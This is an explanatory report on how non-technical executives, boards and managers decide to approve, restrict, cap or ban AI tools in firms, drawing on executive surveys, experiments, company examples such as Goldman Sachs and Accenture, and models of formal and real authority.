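# How non-technical executives decide to adopt or restrict AI inside their firms

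## The decisions firms make about AI and the evidence on them

Companies decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems their people may use, for what work and on what terms. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many of these decisions have concerned generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. They increasingly also concern AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input between steps. The people who make or approve these decisions often have no background in software. They come from finance, law, sales or operations and cannot inspect for themselves how the products work.

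### The actors

A non-technical executive is a senior leader or director whose training and job do not involve building software or AI. Most chief executives, finance chiefs and general counsel (a company's top lawyers) are non-technical, but a chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems, usually is not. The term describes a person's background and is a poor guide to competence. A finance chief who uses a chatbot every day may know its typical errors well and still be unable to test the model behind it.

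A developer trains AI models. A vendor sells AI products, often ones that run on another company's model, and a deployer uses AI systems in its own work. The investment bank Goldman Sachs is a deployer. Its in-house assistant runs on models from the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, according to 凤凰网's *高盛收紧Claude Code等AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary whose coding tools the bank also uses, is a vendor. Anthropic is both a developer and a vendor because it trains the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code. A developer can change how a model behaves, and a vendor can change a product's settings, filters and logs. A deployer often can't change any of these, but it decides whether its staff use the product and for what.

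### From approval to ban

The most permissive decision is to approve a tool for all staff. Goldman Sachs did this in June 2025, when it launched its GS AI Assistant across the firm. About 10,000 employees were already using it.

A narrower decision limits a tool to certain roles or data. In October 2026 Goldman updated its internal guidance to reserve Claude Code and the GitHub tools mainly for engineers. Bankers had previously been free to use them. The bank exempted its "strats", who work between trading, quantitative research and software. Some traders objected because they relied on the tools to monitor client trades and simulate markets. A firm might also limit a tool by data, allowing a chatbot for public documents but not for client files.

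A third option is to cap spending. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm Accenture had set a limit of $29 a month for staff, some of whom had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture charges use above that amount to client projects, according to *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month* (Stan, 2026). In a reply to Forbes, quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), Accenture denied having put "a firm limit" on access and said the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach.

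Firms can also let staff use a tool on condition that a person checks what it produces. A bank might have software draft refusal letters to loan applicants and require a loan officer to read each letter before it goes out. The strictest option is a ban. Samsung Electronics banned ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023 after engineers uploaded internal source code to the chatbot, Bloomberg reported at the time.

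Large American companies no longer typically ban generative AI outright. In *Accountable Acceleration*, Korst and Puntoni (2025) surveyed 801 senior decision-makers at US firms with at least 1,000 employees, and 70% said that their firm let all employees use generative AI (39% without restrictions and 31% with them). Firms with revenue below $250 million were more likely to allow everyone unrestricted use (49%) than firms with revenue of $2 billion or more (23%).

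### Telling a safeguard from a guideline

A written rule about AI may not change what people do. It is a safeguard if it can stop a use of AI, a named person has the power to stop that use, someone checks compliance, and breaches have consequences. A symbolic guideline is a stated rule or principle that no one has the authority, means or duty to enforce. Many rules fall in between, and for those it is useful to identify which conditions are missing.

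The rule "a human reviews AI output" could be applied to the bank's refusal letters as a guideline or as a safeguard. The guideline might read, "Employees should review AI-generated content for accuracy before relying on it." The safeguard would be more detailed. Under it, the case system holds every AI-drafted letter until a loan officer approves it, and the head of lending can suspend the drafting tool. Each month, internal auditors compare fifty approved letters with the applicants' files. If more than two letters contain a material error, the tool is suspended until the risk committee readmits it.

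| Question | The guideline | The safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule stop a use? | No; the letter goes out whether or not anyone has read it | Yes; the system holds the letter until an officer approves it |
| Does a named person hold that power? | No; the duty falls on "employees" in general | Yes; the head of lending can suspend the tool |
| Does anyone check compliance? | No; a review leaves no record | Yes; auditors compare fifty letters a month with the files |
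| Does a breach have consequences? | None stated | Yes; too many errors take the tool out of use |

The audit matters a great deal here because an officer can approve two hundred letters a day without reading them and still satisfy the case system. Only someone who goes back to the files will notice. A rule can therefore pass the test and still protect customers badly if the auditors look for the wrong errors or the threshold is too lenient. The test does identify rules that a firm has no process for enforcing. Management scholars use the term policy-practice decoupling for cases where a firm adopts a policy and then fails to carry it out.

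Spending caps satisfy the four questions fairly easily. Billing software counts every dollar, a budget holder has to authorise spending above the cap, and a user without authorisation gets no further funding. But a cap protects only the budget. No software counts inaccurate or unfair outputs in the same way, so a firm that cares about those has to pay people to look for them.

Many firms seem to skip the expense of checking AI outputs. In Korst and Puntoni's survey, 48% of respondents reported a policy on human oversight of generative AI, and 35% reported one on monitoring and auditing its outputs. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that at least 13% reported an oversight policy but no policy on monitoring and auditing. The same subtraction gives at least 24% for firms with revenue below $250 million and at least 5% for those at $2 billion or more. These figures cover only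 the policies respondents reported, and the survey did not measure how many firms actually carry out the audits.

### Five kinds of evidence

Outsiders rarely see a firm decide about AI, so researchers rely on representative surveys of executives, consultancy and vendor surveys, survey experiments, studies of public disclosures, and procurement documents. Each source draws on different people in the firm, which largely explains its biases.

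A representative executive survey questions senior people at firms sampled so that each kind, from small builders to large banks, appears in roughly its true proportion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined four such surveys, covering almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The American and British teams recruit respondents by telephone to confirm their positions, and do not pay them. Such surveys are the best available way to learn how common AI use is, but a poor way to learn what a firm decided, because the questions have to be short. A company counts as an AI user whether one person drafts emails with a chatbot or its whole claims department runs on agents. Executives may also be unaware of shadow AI, the tools that employees use without the firm's approval.

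Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the respondent and the question. In November 2025, 78% of the American executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that their firm used some form of AI. The US Census Bureau's business survey put the share of firms using AI at about 18% in December. Yotzov and colleagues point out that the people who fill in the Census form are typically not executives and may not know whether their firm uses AI. That is plausible but unlikely to be the full explanation, and they also list timing, wording and sample composition as reasons why surveys differ.

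German figures diverge just as widely. KPMG's *AI is transforming the German economy faster than expected* (2026) reports that 98% of companies have an initial AI strategy. Friedrich and Kagerl, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, found that 24% of German establishments used generative AI in 2025, while 65% of the German firms in Yotzov and colleagues' data used some kind of AI in January 2026. All three figures can be true, because a strategy is a plan, an establishment is a single, often small, workplace, and "some kind of AI" includes robotics and older forms of machine learning.

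Consultancies and vendors ask more detailed questions than central banks do, including about policy, so their surveys are hard to avoid on this subject. But they also sell advice or software to the people they survey. Many recruit respondents through paid online panels, where it is difficult to know who is answering. Yotzov and colleagues cite earlier research in which impostors made up more than 80% of respondents in some searches for rare groups. Genuine respondents also have reasons to flatter their firms. In Korst and Puntoni's survey, which the marketing consultancy GBK Collective carried out with the Wharton School, 73% of decision-makers thought their organisation was adopting generative AI faster than others, and 9% thought it was slower. Vice presidents and above were more likely than middle managers to report a positive return on the investment (81% against 69%). Middle managers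 may be closer to the facts, but they may also be under pressure to feign success, as the interviews in Tech Policy Press' *In weak job market, middle managers increasingly forced to feign AI success* suggest.

ZEW's *Generative AI Reaches the Board Room*, based on a February 2025 survey of about 1,200 German companies, links executives' expectations of the technology to their own use of it. In the information economy, 93% of executives who used language models both privately and at work expected positive effects on productivity. Among executives with no experience, 37% expected no effect and 21% a negative one. A single survey cannot show whether using the tools makes executives more confident or whether confident executives are more likely to try them.

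Survey experiments are designed to settle that sort of question. Researchers give randomly chosen respondents different information and compare their later answers, so any difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the information. The weakness is usually that they measure stated intentions, which don't commit anyone to act. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers one of three short videos, then asked them to rate on five-point scales how far they intended to adopt AI or argue for it. The managers came from Prolific, a paid online panel, and ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran a similar experiment on more than a thousand US managers. Brookings'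 *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices* explains that they measured intent by the number of business processes, from zero to ten or more, in which a manager would adopt AI over the following year, and the average was 3.4.

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports an experiment that gave German tax advisors expert estimates of how much of their profession's work a computer could do. The resulting change in beliefs raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from 71%. Among advisors who had not heard of AI tools for tax work, it raised the share who clicked through to information about them by 2.4 points, from 81%. Hiring plans did not change, and neither did the number of vacancies the firms posted over the following months. Brüll and colleagues conclude that intentions translate into actions. That seems too strong,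 because clicking a link takes little effort, vacancies measure staffing, and neither shows that a practice bought an AI tool.

In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) randomised the information respondents received about AI's productivity gains and its spread within their industry, then followed their firms. Among firms where the respondent had high decision authority, those whose respondent had changed beliefs were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. In other studies, answers from people without such authority may therefore reveal little about what their firms will do.

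Studies of public disclosures use annual reports, regulatory filings and published AI principles instead of respondents' answers, which lets researchers compare many firms over many years. But lawyers and investor-relations staff write these texts for outsiders, most of the texts come from listed companies, and a firm may have rules it does not disclose. Accenture, for example, described the same policy differently in its reply to Forbes and in its internal memo. Leaked memos are also biased, because employees are more likely to leak a cut than a routine approval.

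Procurement documents (the questionnaires, tenders and contracts that pass between buyer and supplier) are the evidence closest to the decision. Purchasing staff and lawyers write them, so they record those departments' concerns. Most private contracts are confidential, so researchers have to rely on public-sector tenders and standard terms. They also cannot tell from a question on a form whether a bad answer would have stopped the purchase.

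Most of this research records intentions or self-reports rather than observed decisions. Few studies separate technical from non-technical leaders. Most sort people by rank or job title, and a general manager may be a former engineer. The study of tax advisors is a partial exception, because everyone in its sample trained in something other than software. Korst and Puntoni's split by department is a rough substitute. In their data, 47% of decision-makers in IT called themselves experts in generative AI, compared with 18% in general management. In legal departments the figure was 35%, up from 12% a year earlier. Some of that rise is presumably due to learning, and some may be due to a looser idea of what an expert is.

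## Who in the firm makes the decision

A team that wants a new AI tool usually needs agreement from several departments. Each controls something different, such as money or access to data, so a proposal can fail even if nobody senior opposes it. Firms also arrange these approvals differently. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found no clear best practice for where in a firm to place the people responsible for AI.

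### From request to approval

Suppose a bank's lending department wants to buy software that drafts refusal letters to loan applicants. The table shows a typical path for the decision, although in a small firm one person might handle several steps.

| Who | Can approve | Can delay by | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending department | Nothing; it proposes the tool | Answering reviewers' questions late | Yes, by dropping the proposal |
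| IT and security | Access to the bank's systems and data | Asking for tests | Yes; the tool is useless without access |
| Legal and privacy | The contract and the use of personal data | Negotiating terms with the vendor | Often they only advise, and an executive may accept the risk |
| Finance and procurement | The money | Asking for a trial or a rival bid | Yes, unless a manager's own budget covers the cost |
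| AI committee, if the firm has one | High-risk uses | Asking for changes | Depends on the powers the firm has given it |
| Chief executive and executive team | Anything the board has not reserved for itself | Leaving it off the agenda | Yes, and they can usually overrule the departments |
| Board | Strategy, very large spending and limits on risk | Asking for more information | Yes, but it rarely sees a single tool |

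The head of lending would normally act as the tool's sponsor, the manager who proposes it and gathers the facts. Weare (2023), a lawyer at the software company Collibra, describes such a process in *AI governance as an enterprise business initiative*. Collibra's sponsors fill in questionnaires on a tool's purpose, data, expected return and human oversight before the data, analytics and legal teams review it. The company starts from the intended use because knowing the model alone isn't enough to judge the risk. A model that may be harmless for drafting marketing copy could treat applicants unfairly when used to assess loans.

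Someone then has to send the request to the right reviewers. Under the procedure in McGill University's *AI Governance*, staff submit a request even to switch on an AI feature in software the university already has. Purchasing controls can miss this case. If the bank's loan software gained a letter-drafting feature at no extra charge, finance would have no new purchase to stop.

IT and security staff can also enforce a partial approval. *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a firm that approves a tool for internal productivity but not for customer complaints or health information. A privacy team can write that distinction down, but it has little effect until security staff build it into the access controls.

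Legal review can take a long time even when no one refuses approval. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI approvals, describes a six-week approval in which three teams sent out overlapping questionnaires and a privacy lawyer attended a meeting about a tool that used no personal data. Credo AI benefits if manual approval looks slow, so this is an illustration, not evidence of how long approvals usually take. A trial can be a more useful delay. According to NetApp's *AI governance and operations committee*, the data storage company tests each new tool on a small scale and assesses users' productivity before adopting it.

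Some firms send the riskiest proposals to a committee. In an IAPP survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024, 39% said their organisation had a committee that dealt with AI, according to Fuelle and Sentinella. At the payments company Mastercard, a specialist team screens AI projects and passes any that might be high-risk to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also sends its high-risk projects to a council of senior executives, and its definition of high risk can include uses that involve children. Both councils review projects and give guidance, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether either can refuse one.

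Many of the executives in charge of AI governance work in commercial roles. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 200 people who decide their company's AI governance strategy or know it thoroughly. They most often worked in strategy (26%), marketing and communications (20%), and business development and sales (17%). Only 46% said their company had fully set up a board or executive committee with a defined AI remit, and another 46% said this was in progress.

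### The chief executive and the board

The chief executive often sets AI strategy personally. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors in March 2026, all from companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. About three-quarters of the respondents came from private companies. Among the chief executives, 47% said they led on AI in practice, and 39% of directors said the chief executive did. Both groups most often thought the executive leadership team should be accountable. Fewer than 10% of either group wanted a chief AI officer to lead.

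BCG concludes that chief executives do more than their share of the work. That is hard to establish because BCG asked who should be "ultimately accountable" and then who "actually sets" the decisions. A respondent could reasonably want the whole executive team to be accountable for AI and the chief executive to decide. BCG also calls support for the executive team a majority view, although no answer in its chart exceeds 47%.

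Chief executives and directors disagree about how fast to adopt AI. According to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*, 61% of chief executives think their boards are moving too fast, and more than a third think their board overestimates which human abilities AI can replace. In written comments, one chief executive wanted directors to be "more cautious and deliberate", while one director wanted the chief executive to push the organisation to look for opportunities more aggressively.

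As The Next Web points out, the survey measured perceptions, and some boards may be right to push. The answers therefore don't show that boards are moving too fast. Chief executives also have a personal interest in the timetable, because they have to meet it. On average, they thought 35% of their performance evaluation depended on returns from AI, whereas directors put the figure at 27%.

BCG suggests that directors who know little about AI push for speed because they fear missing out. The evidence for this is thin. The accompanying chart covers only directors who were uncertain of their own AI knowledge, and they appear to make up 2% of those surveyed, or about five people.

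### Where directors get their knowledge

Three-quarters of the directors in BCG's survey said they understood AI at least as well as their peers. Yet 66% of directors in a McKinsey survey said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, according to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026). Both results can be true, because a director can know as much as their peers and still know very little about AI.

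Julie Bedard, a partner at BCG, recommends that chief executives teach their boards about AI themselves instead of leaving it to a technology chief or an outside consultant. This makes some sense, because a chief executive knows the business and can show directors what the current tools do there. But the board also has to judge the chief executive's plans and, as The Next Web points out, it can't do that independently if the chief executive is its main source on AI.

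Suppose a chief executive wants AI agents to handle most customer complaints, and chooses the vendor, the demonstration and the error rate that goes into the board papers. Directors might ask good questions about all three and still not learn that the agents fail on complaints in a second language, because nobody showed them any such complaints. The chief executive may also be unaware of the failures.

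On AI, as on other subjects, boards depend on management for most of their information. A listed company's board also has an external auditor to check the accounts, but few boards have anything similar for AI. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, found that they built up AI capability more through management briefings and director education than through recruitment or formal governance. Only 17% of boards have an AI education plan for directors, according to a National Association of Corporate Directors report cited by Axios.

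A board could instead hire an independent expert who reports to it regularly. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors lists this option in MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance*, along with educating the whole board and appointing a director who knows AI. The expert gives the board a second source of information only if the board chooses the expert and management does not edit the reports.

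### What counts as an AI skill

Appointing a director who knows AI looks like the most direct remedy. Morgan Stanley found that 68% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 already have at least one non-executive director with AI skills, and 24% have three or more. Non-executive directors sit on the board but do not help run the company.

The figure depends on a generous definition of "skills". The data come from ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. ISS tags directors as having AI skills if they have prior experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic. It relies on company disclosures for this, and nobody tests the directors. About 17% of non-executive directors have the tag, but only 13% of those have been a chief technology officer. About 62% of the tagged directors joined their board in 2022 or earlier, so few companies can have chosen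 them for experience with generative AI.

Companies also have some control over the evidence of their directors' AI expertise. Analysts may infer expertise from a director's biography, but *AI in Focus in 2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that some companies now list AI in the skills tables they publish for shareholders. Companies that want to look prepared have a reason to report AI expertise in those tables.

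Other counts are far lower. Axios cites a report that found that 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) finds that 16% of 3,048 US companies had a director with "specialized AI skills", using data from January 2026, five months before Morgan Stanley's. Many of those companies are smaller than those in the S&P 500, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. ISS counted 128 companies with two or more such directors in the five sectors where these skills were most common. Morgan Stanley's 24% implies about 120 companies with three or more in the S&P 500 alone. Boards rarely change that much in five months, so broader tagging or fuller disclosure may well account for some of the rise.

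A board with a skilled director doesn't necessarily oversee AI, either. ISS-Corporate (2026) found that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025, though some boards surely do more than they disclose. Investors can't tell from any of these figures whether a director could challenge a weak proposal, for example by asking how a vendor calculated its error rate.

### Formal and real authority

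The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a general explanation of why a board with the right to decide may not control the decision. It calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none. Neither knows at first what any project is worth, but each can put effort into finding out.

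Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project he likes best, and she accepts it because choosing blindly could turn out worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The superior's expected payoff is therefore

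*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her effort.

Suppose a board learns enough to judge 20% of AI proposals itself, the chief executive understands 90% of them, and α is 0.6. The board decides 20% of cases itself and follows the chief executive in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Nothing happens in the other 8%. The board has formal authority over every proposal, but the chief executive has real authority over most of them. Not counting its effort, the board can expect about 0.63*B* (0.2*B* + 0.72 × 0.6*B*).

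If the board informed itself half the time and the chief executive worked just as hard, the board's payoff would rise to 0.77*B*. But closer oversight would probably make the chief executive search less, because a subordinate benefits from finding a good project only when the superior is uninformed and accepts the recommendation. This is a reason to let teams decide on low-risk tools themselves and save the board's attention for proposals that could do serious harm.

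Aghion and Tirole apply the idea to companies. They observe that top executives may dominate the board, yet often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects. Overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more likely. They note that directors who take no interest in an annual report until the documents arrive usually have to accept it. A board that first sees an AI strategy a week before the vote is in much the same position.

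The model fits less well when an AI tool could do the firm more harm than good, for example by leaking client files. Its main version assumes that the subordinate's favourite project always does the superior at least some good. An executive who cannot judge the risk of harm may have good reason to refuse the tool, so lack of knowledge can lead to a ban as well as to approval without scrutiny.

### Managers as gatekeepers

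People well below the executive team can also hold real authority. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misinformed the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few of the factories adopted it. They suspected that managers might slow down AI in a similar way. Many managers in their own survey had some say in adopting technology. About 30% of the Americans and 21% of the British said these decisions lay wholly or mostly with their team, while 44% and 52% said they lay wholly or mostly at the corporate level. The rest said the decisions were shared.

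Merritt and colleagues used a video experiment to test how news about AI changes managers' plans. They pre-registered their analysis plan before the main survey in November 2025. The experiment used three two-minute videos. One gave neutral facts about AI companies and served as the control, another summarised research on how AI raises productivity, and the third covered evidence that AI displaces jobs. The managers reported their plans for AI and how they expected their staff numbers to change.

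The video about job displacement cut managers' intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations of the control group's answers. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with about half of the control group itself. Staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations. The managers who watched the video therefore wanted less AI and fewer staff, whereas managers who saw AI mainly as a replacement for staff would presumably have wanted more AI and fewer staff.

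However, the managers did not turn against AI. Their average willingness to argue for expanding its use fell only from about 3.7 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, and on average they still expected their teams to grow, though by less. Staffing intentions fell mostly in the United States. The fall in Britain was small and statistically insignificant, although the gap between the countries narrowed once the researchers accounted for managers' existing plans and their firms' policies.

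The video with evidence about productivity had no consistently significant average effect on advocacy. It raised advocacy by 0.11 standard deviations in the simplest comparison, but the effect was smaller and no longer significant in checks on a smaller sample with more controls. Most managers probably learned little from the video, since more than 70% already felt positive about AI. Among managers whose teams seldom used AI, it raised advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations.

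Merritt and colleagues present their results as evidence about middle managers, but supervisors and low-level managers made up 47% of the Americans and 60% of the British in the sample, and executives only 6% and 3%. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how chief executives or finance chiefs would react.

The experiment also measured only managers' intentions, not whether they later bought, delayed or blocked a tool, and it didn't examine what happens when a manager and an executive disagree. The paper's claim that managers can be "decisive bottlenecks" is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A chief executive who promotes AI as a way to cut jobs might well lose the support of the managers who have to introduce it, and a study of real deployments could measure how often this happens.

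## What pushes executives to adopt

Companies' AI budgets are growing faster than the results their executives report. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, and found that companies planned to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, twice the previous year's share. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that nearly four in five chief executives still rank AI as a top investment priority for the next three years.

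Executives may spend on AI because they expect it to make the firm more productive, because rivals are spending, because directors and investors want them to, or because they fear for their own jobs. The motive affects what happens after the purchase. Executives who expect a gain have a reason to measure it, and the measurements will often expose the tool's errors too, while those who only want to keep up with a rival can announce the purchase without checking the results.

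### What executives expect to gain

Yotzov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on expected gains. They asked almost 6,000 executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

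| | Firms using AI | No effect on jobs, past three years | No effect on productivity, past three years | Forecast productivity gain, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | over 90% | 89% | 1.4% |

The most common use was generating text, at 41% of firms. The 69% figure is higher than a simple count of companies would give, because the researchers weighted firms by employment everywhere except Australia, and large firms are more likely to use AI. But weighting explains only part of the gap with official figures. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and 49% of those with at least 250.

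About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not yet affected jobs or productivity at their firms. Some of those firms don't use AI, but even among firms that do, at least about five in six executives reported no effect on productivity. The average productivity gain across all firms was 0.29% over three years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. That is a modest productivity gain of less than half a per cent a year. Executives' expectations varied widely, with 60% expecting no effect on productivity and 12% expecting a gain of more than 5%. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase the number of jobs at their firms by 0.5%.

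Yet 75% of firms expected to use AI during those three years, and only 40% expected any effect on productivity. So at least 35% expected to use AI without expecting it to affect productivity, and a forecast of higher productivity can't be their reason for using it. Some of these firms may value better quality, which can take time to show up in sales per employee. Others may pay so little for AI that they need little reason to use it.

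The executives who made these forecasts used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average. About 28% did not use it at work, 41% used it for up to an hour a week, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. Use is rising quickly. Among British executives, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. An executive can learn in an hour that a chatbot drafts emails well, but that experience is a poor guide to whether AI could run a claims department.

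Yotzov and colleagues argue that their respondents are good forecasters because firms that expected faster growth in sales and employment usually got it. But in one of the surveys, a firm that expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than another firm's typically saw them grow only about 5 points faster. Executives also have years of practice at forecasting sales and very little at forecasting the effects of AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that the share of respondents who reported AI-related job cuts was about half the share who had expected them a year earlier.

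### Why finance chiefs report larger gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs, at American firms around the same time. On average they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone, whereas the American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey put the gain at less than 0.3% over three years.

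Much of the difference comes from the question. Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, which gave the 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and how it had changed employment, and calculated a second figure:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain would be 1.5%. The average implied gain was 0.6%, a third of what the same people had reported directly. The 0.6% is the fairer figure to compare with Yotzov and colleagues' result, because they defined productivity as sales per employee. The remaining gap between the two surveys may come from who joins each one and how the answer options divide up small changes. The typical firm in both surveys saw no gain, with the median finance chief reporting zero for 2025.

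Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gains are real but slow to reach revenue. For example, an accounts team that closes the books two days sooner is more productive even if revenue hasn't risen yet. They note that in every sector, the gains finance chiefs reported for 2025 roughly match the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026. But the same people made the 2026 forecast, so the match shows only that their answers are consistent. Staff may also spend the time they save on work that brings in no money, or executives may overestimate how much time AI saves.

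The finance chiefs also rated their motives for investing in AI, from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency scored highest, at 2.9, followed by labour productivity and better decisions at 2.7 each. Cutting labour costs scored 2.0. Among firms that had not invested, 42% thought the technology was too immature, 36% cited untrained staff and 36% cited privacy.

These answers support the view that executives adopt AI for the gains, but the list of motives did not include keeping up with competitors, satisfying investors or protecting one's job. A finance chief who bought AI because a rival did would have had to choose another motive.

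### Returns so far

Surveys of returns from AI seem to contradict each other. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and about a quarter had seen lower costs. In August 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. But 80% of leaders at large American companies reported positive returns in the October 2026 wave of the Wharton survey, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

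These findings can all be true, because a return can be positive and still small. Only 28% of the Wharton leaders called their returns strongly positive. A manager can see a good return on a cheap licence that saves each user an hour a month, but the saving won't show up in the company's accounts unless the firm sells more or spends less. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same gap within one survey, where 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit. An executive who generalises from personal experience could therefore overestimate, in good faith, how much AI will add to the firm's profit.

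PwC suggests that firms get little from AI partly because only 51% have formalised their approach to its risks, which keeps projects small. It cites a correlation between responsible AI practices and financial performance. But that correlation could arise because profitable firms can afford more risk staff, and PwC sells advice on responsible AI. In the Wharton results, departments that measured AI against growth were more likely to report strong returns than those that measured only efficiency (35% compared with 13%), but departments may choose the measure that makes their results look better.

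Comparisons between firms are more favourable to AI. The economics consultancy Cebr (2026) cites a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, which suggests that adoption raises revenue per employee. Such studies have to separate the effect of AI from how productive the firms already were, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on productivity growth across the American economy have been small so far.

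### Imitating rivals

If the gains are this uncertain, an executive might look at what other firms do. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attributed the growing similarity of organisations in the same field, even when it doesn't make them more efficient, to pressure from governments and powerful partners, shared professional training, and imitation under uncertainty. Organisations that understand a technology poorly, have vague goals or face an uncertain environment tend to copy others that look successful. A non-technical executive choosing an AI system often faces all three conditions.

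Copying rivals can be a sensible way to save on research, but it can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose two banks each test an AI tool, like the results and buy it. A third bank's test goes badly. Its executives see that two rivals bought the tool, infer that two tests went well, decide their own result was probably a fluke, and buy it too. A fourth bank reasons the same way. Eventually a hundred banks use the tool, and only two good tests support the decision. Economists call this an information cascade.

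Executives who imitate rivals are also more likely to copy visible steps, such as appointing a chief AI officer, than internal practices, such as a monthly audit of refusal letters. In 2025, 60% of the firms in Korst and Puntoni's survey had a chief AI officer. The appointment may be useful. In the 2026 wave, 58% of firms with such an officer reported strong returns, against 24% of firms that gave the job to an existing executive. But the returns may have come first, since a firm that already does well from AI can more easily justify the post.

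Direct evidence of imitation is scarce, partly because few executives would admit to it. BCG asked chief executives what best described their feelings about investing in AI. In the United States, 52% were confident that it would pay off and 23% felt "pressured to act or risk falling behind". In Britain the figures were 44% and 26%, while in India they were 76% and 3%. Korst and Puntoni suggest that fear of missing out may have driven much of the early spending on generative AI, but they offer this as background, not as a finding.

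### Boards and investors

Most chief executives think their board wants to move too fast on AI, but the evidence about investors is more indirect. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, where executives present results to investors. AI's effects on productivity aren't clear in aggregate data, so executives may be noticing improvements before statisticians can, or they may be saying what investors want to hear.

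Eisfeldt and co-authors, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that firms whose staff did work highly exposed to AI gained about 5% in relative value in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. These firms had barely had time to adopt anything, so investors were pricing in what AI might do for them. This gives executives a reason to look as if they are using it.

However, researcher Mark Ma's Fortune article *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports no measurable link between management's optimism about AI and productivity. Investors who reward optimistic talk may therefore be encouraging more of it rather than productivity gains.

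### The executive's own career

Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey believed that their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". A later BCG newsletter restated this as half of them thinking they could lose their position unless AI produced returns that year. The original question is broader, because a chief executive who cancels a failing project, or refuses to start one, may also be getting the strategy right. The answers therefore do not show that all of these executives feel pushed to buy more AI.

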